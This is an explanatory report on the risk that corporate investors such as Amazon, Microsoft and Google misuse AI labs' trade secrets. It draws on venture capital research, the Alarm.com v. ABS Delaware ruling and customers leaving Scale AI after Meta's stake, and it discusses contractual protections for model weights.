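Dushnitsky and Lenox (2005), in *When do incumbents learn from entrepreneurial ventures?*, compared companies that invested in start-ups with companies that did not. The more a company invested, the more patents it produced, even when the researchers gave more weight to patents with more citations. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine that interviewed Dushnitsky, a company also needs strong research of its own to learn much from start-ups. Google's researchers could therefore start using Anthropic's training code almost at once, while a pension fund would gain little from reading it.

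In a companion paper, *When do firms undertake R&D by investing in new ventures?* (2005), Dushnitsky and Lenox found that companies invest more in industries where the law protects inventions poorly. Inventors in those industries tend to keep their work secret, and buying shares may be the only way to see it.

Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* finds that companies also tend to start investing when their own research is going badly. They pick start-ups that work on similar technology but know things they don't, absorb what the start-ups develop, and close the investment arm once their own innovation recovers. One cloud company in the FTC study described its AI partnership in similar terms, as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Ma's finding weakens the evidence that investing leads to more patents, because a company that starts investing after a bad spell might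 have recovered anyway.

Patent counts are only indirect evidence of misappropriation. An investor may patent more because a start-up willingly taught it something, and a company that copied a secret method might never patent it. Lawsuits are more direct evidence. Knowledge at Wharton lists disputes in which inventors accused McAfee, Medtronic and Rockwell of taking secrets during talks about an investment or takeover, but these were only accusations.

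### When founders accept a "shark"

Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008), in *Swimming with Sharks*, followed 701 American technology start-ups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. Their "sharks" are investors that have resources a start-up badly needs but might also take its technology. An ordinary company, as opposed to a venture fund, joined about one round in five. The table gives the change in the chance of a corporate investor when each condition rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation:

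| Condition | Change in the chance of a corporate investor |
| --- | --- |
| Larger funding round | 10% higher |
| Industry that needs more factories and equipment | 4% higher |
| Later funding round | 4% higher |
| Industry where secrecy protects inventions well | 2% higher |
| Industry where patents protect inventions well | No clear effect |

Founders seem to have accepted the risk of a corporate investor taking their technology mainly when they needed a lot of money. But Katila and colleagues measured need by the size of the funding round, which weakens the evidence, since a round may be large because a rich company joined it.

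Waiting until a later round to take corporate money helps a start-up because its invention is by then part of a finished product, and an investor has less chance to redirect it. One venture capitalist warned that a start-up that takes corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". Waiting would help an AI lab less, because its most valuable secret is often its next model, which is unfinished even at an established lab. Patents also suit labs badly, because a lab would have to publish its training method and could rarely tell whether a rival was using it in the rival's own data centre.

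In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) studied 1,646 young ventures that raised money in the 1990s. A start-up was less likely to have a corporate investor from its own industry where legal protection for inventions was weak, and more likely where it was strong. Their explanation is that a company won't invest until it has seen the invention, and a founder who can't protect the invention is afraid to show it.

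Dushnitsky and Shaver counted deals that did not happen, not thefts. Some companies may have declined to invest because they could already copy the invention without paying for it. At most, the pattern suggests that founders thought theft was a real danger.

AI labs have weak patent protection and compete directly with several of their investors, so if they had followed this pattern, many of their deals would not have happened. The labs probably went ahead because few other companies could supply enough computing power. Their willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence that they considered the risk small.

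Founders can also rely on other people to deter an investor from stealing. Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger (2012) point out in *The Interplay of Legal, Temporal and Social Defenses* that legal protection is expensive for a company with little money. *Social defences technology ventures and funding partners* (Battistini, 2015) summarises later work by the same researchers, in which a start-up with weak secrecy can get some protection from its other relationships. A well-connected venture fund, for example, can warn other founders about a company that steals. This threat would worry Amazon or Google less, since a lab that needs vast numbers of chips has few alternatives to them.

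### When an investor also backs a rival

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest research on shared investors concerns venture funds, which usually want only a financial return. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied all 147 venture-backed American start-ups founded between 1986 and 2007 to make devices for minimally invasive surgery. Sharing an investor with one competitor was associated with 30% fewer new products getting past the US regulator each year.

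The drop was about 55% if the investor had funded the competitor for more rounds, and about 56% if the investor was based closer to the competitor. A start-up gained 21% if it was closer to the shared investor than its competitor was. These results are consistent with investors passing information to their favourites, and one person in the industry told Pahnke and colleagues that funds were "reselling what they've learned from other companies". But the researchers never observed a leak, and an investor might also give its favourite more time, money and introductions, which would produce similar figures.

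*Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2020) found that start-ups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more money and failed less often. Li, Liu and Taylor found that 39% of drug start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor. When one start-up in such a pair made progress, the other became less likely to advance its own project, but only in limited circumstances, such as in markets with few competitors.

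The order of the investments may explain some of the disagreement. *Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025), which used data on technology start-ups from 2008 to 2021, found that a start-up tended to do worse after its investor backed a competitor. The competitor raised at least 48% more capital than start-ups that shared no investor with a competitor. Part of this advantage comes from investors getting better at choosing companies in a field they already know. When the two investments came in the same year, both start-ups benefited.

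Amazon backed Anthropic before OpenAI, and Microsoft backed OpenAI before Anthropic, so the order of investment does not clearly favour either lab. Neither lab depends on an investor's advice the way a small device maker does. But Amazon and Microsoft, unlike a venture fund, have AI models of their own to improve.

### What a lab would have to prove in court

The home-security company Alarm.com sued one of its investors, the private equity firm ABS, accusing it of misusing Alarm's secrets. The suit was filed in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. ABS had bought 80% of Alarm's votes in 2009, and an ABS partner chaired Alarm's board. That partner left in August 2016. About a year later, ABS bought a large stake in Resolution, a direct competitor, and put a different partner on Resolution's board.

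In his ruling, Laster (2018), in *Alarm.com Holdings, Inc. v. ABS Capital Partners, Inc., et al*, set out what a company has to establish under Delaware's trade-secret law:

1. A trade secret exists.
2. The company passed it to the defendant.
3. Both sides understood, even if they never said so, that the defendant would keep it secret.
4. The defendant misappropriated it, for example by theft, or by using or disclosing it despite a duty not to.

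Most American states have similar laws. Information usually counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A lab that let an investor's engineers browse its training code without restrictions might therefore lose its case because it couldn't show that the code was a trade secret.

Laster assumed that Alarm could meet the first three conditions but dismissed the case on the fourth. Alarm's only evidence was that ABS had invested in a competitor, which Alarm had repeatedly agreed to allow. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Misappropriation Claims Against Private Equity Investor* (2019). A lab that consents to its investor building rival models would probably have the same difficulty. It would need some evidence that its secrets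 went into a rival model, since the model's existence alone would prove nothing.

Direct proof of misuse is rare, so a court can infer it from circumstances. But independent invention is lawful, and the company that sues has to persuade the court that it didn't happen. If Amazon's researchers began using a training method a year after Anthropic discovered it, they might have worked it out from published papers, hired someone who knew it, or guessed it from Claude's behavior. Rival labs released their own reasoning models less than a year after OpenAI's o1, so the timing would not look suspicious. Knowledge of which experiments failed is even harder to trace, because it saves an investor money without leaving any sign in the finished model.

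Weights are much easier to identify. Two companies would never arrive at the same trillion numbers by chance, so a copy on an unauthorized machine would be close to conclusive evidence, though the lab would have trouble finding it.

### Whom each protection stops

The table compares the usual protections against four ways in which a lab could lose its secrets through an investor.

| Protection | Deliberate misuse by a company that fears a lawsuit | Theft by the investor's own staff | Theft by an outsider who breaks into the investor | Unnoticed use of ideas |
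| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence limited to certain uses | Usually stops it | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Weights delivered only on a trigger | Stops misuse of weights until delivery | Stops theft of weights until delivery | Stops theft of weights until delivery | No effect |
| Separate "clean" teams | Usually stops it | Fewer people could steal | Fewer accounts to attack | Reduces it |
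| Observers leave technical sessions | Protects what they miss | Protects what they miss | Protects what they miss | Protects what they miss |
| Limits on embedded staff | Usually stops it | Fewer people could steal | Fewer accounts to attack | Reduces it |
| Audits and breach notices | Deters it | May detect it | May detect it sooner | Rarely detects it |
| Non-voting shares | Stops pressure through votes only | No effect | No effect | No effect |

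Rules on how an investor may use a secret protect it only if the investor obeys them. Withholding the secret also prevents spies and thieves from stealing it from the investor.

A start-up can limit how an investor uses its information. Before investing, ABS agreed to use Alarm's information "solely for the purpose of evaluating the Proposed Transaction". An AI lab could similarly let an investor run its model for customers but forbid using the model's weights or answers to train a competing one. To enforce this, the lab would probably need to see the investor's training records, so it should ask for that right in the contract.

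ABS's later agreement with Alarm exempted anything ABS developed independently. A lab could accept that exemption if the investor agreed to keep dated records of its research and produce them in a dispute. The investor would then have to show where an idea came from. Delaware's trade-secret law still allows claims for breach of contract, so a well-written contract can protect a lab more than the law does by itself.

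Such promises can also expire. ABS's first agreement lasted three years, and the later one ended when Alarm listed its shares in 2015. A lab preparing to go public should check that its investors' duty of secrecy will continue after the listing.

If an investor is to get the weights only when the lab fails, the parties need to agree in advance who decides whether it has failed. A neutral expert could decide, because an investor that wanted the weights might declare a failure too readily and a struggling lab might deny one. Such a clause gives much less protection if the investor already hosts the model.

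ABS's first agreement allowed only people who "need to know" to see Alarm's information. Its 2012 agreement was much looser, letting ABS show confidential information to its lawyers, accountants, employees, former partners who still had a financial interest and even prospective partners, provided they were bound to secrecy. A lab that signed a clause like that could not know how many people had its confidential information.

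A cloud company could keep the engineers who run a lab's model away from those who build the company's own, which would prevent much accidental copying. This would work less well if one executive ran both teams, since the executive could move people or budgets based on what the first team had learned. Separation also helps the investor in court. ABS put a different partner on Resolution's board, and Alarm then had no evidence that the two partners had shared information.

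Some of Alarm's investors could send an observer to board meetings. Under the 2009 agreement, they lost this right if they invested in a competitor, although the rule didn't apply to ABS. From 2012, Alarm could also exclude an observer from any discussion of "highly confidential or sensitive information", but its complaint did not allege that Alarm ever did so. Asking Amazon's representative to leave is awkward when Amazon supplies the lab's chips, so a lab might do better to routinely exclude all observers from technical sessions.

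Alarm also said that some information was "too sensitive to ever be placed in writing". But the 2012 agreement protected only information that Alarm had identified in writing as confidential, so it may not have covered Alarm's most sensitive secrets. A lab can avoid this by having its contract cover spoken information too.

Capping the number of engineers an investor sends to the lab helps less than controlling what they can open. An engineer who comes to speed up a finished model, for example, does not need the pretraining code or the results of failed experiments. The lab could also require the investor to keep these engineers off competing models for a year after they return. This would not stop an engineer from resigning and joining another rival, particularly in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements.

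The investor ABS promised to protect Alarm's information as carefully as its own. This common clause is weak protection for model weights, because an investor that is careless with its own secrets can be equally careless with the lab's. A lab could instead require specific controls, such as two-person approval for every copy, and send its own auditors to check them.

A lab's right to prompt notice of a breach is useful only if the investor hosting its systems detects it. In 2023, the State Department discovered before Microsoft did that hackers were reading the department's email on Microsoft's systems. A lab would therefore gain more from seeing its host's access logs than from the host's promise to report breaches.

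### Why customers left Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that hires people to write and label training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Meta's shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale's other customers still feared that data they shared with Scale could expose their strategies to a rival, Verdict wrote, citing Reuters. A lab's orders for training data can reveal which skills it is trying to improve.

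It is less certain which customers left because of the deal. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, and that Microsoft and xAI were pulling back. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not respond.

OpenAI did confirm that it was leaving Scale, but its case is weaker evidence because Scale had met only a small part of its data needs and OpenAI had begun to wind down the work before Meta invested. OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would keep working with Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out (Fortune, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*).

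If the Reuters report is right, some of the largest AI developers thought a rival's non-voting stake in a supplier was reason enough to leave that supplier, and they didn't wait for proof of a leak. This is good evidence that they take the risk seriously, but not that Meta obtained anything.

Leaving Scale was also fairly easy, because other companies sell training data. Anthropic has not left Google's cloud, although Google hosts its weights and owns a larger business that competes with it. Developers seem to act on this fear only when they can easily switch suppliers. Switching does not remove the risk, since hackers later broke into Mercor, one of Scale's competitors.

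### Bargaining with a company the lab needs

A lab that can train its models on only one company's machines has little leverage to demand audits or send observers out of the room. Small start-ups also have little bargaining power. Leccese cites research in which the typical venture-backed founder received a single offer. Pahnke and colleagues describe founders who do not ask venture funds to sign confidentiality agreements, because funds dislike signing them and consider the request amateurish.

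The start-ups that large companies most want to invest in often have other offers. One corporate investor told Katila and colleagues that it tried to reassure founders by not asking for unusual rights to information and by welcoming a second corporate investor. Leading AI labs often have other offers too. Amazon, for example, would probably not want to lose Anthropic's business to Google over an audit clause.

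The best time to use this influence is before signing. Once a lab has committed to ten years of minimum payments, it can no longer credibly threaten to leave, and the investor has little reason to accept new restrictions.

Taking several investors would strengthen the lab's bargaining position, but if each of them also hosts its models, thieves have more places to steal the weights from. The lab could reduce this risk by, for example, selling shares to three cloud companies but keeping its strongest models with only one or two of them. To make a threat to move believable, it could adapt its software to the third company's chips and test it there with an older or dummy model. Engineers would have to maintain code for machines the lab hardly used, and the third company would still learn something about how the software works, but it would not hold the newest model's weights unless the lab moved.
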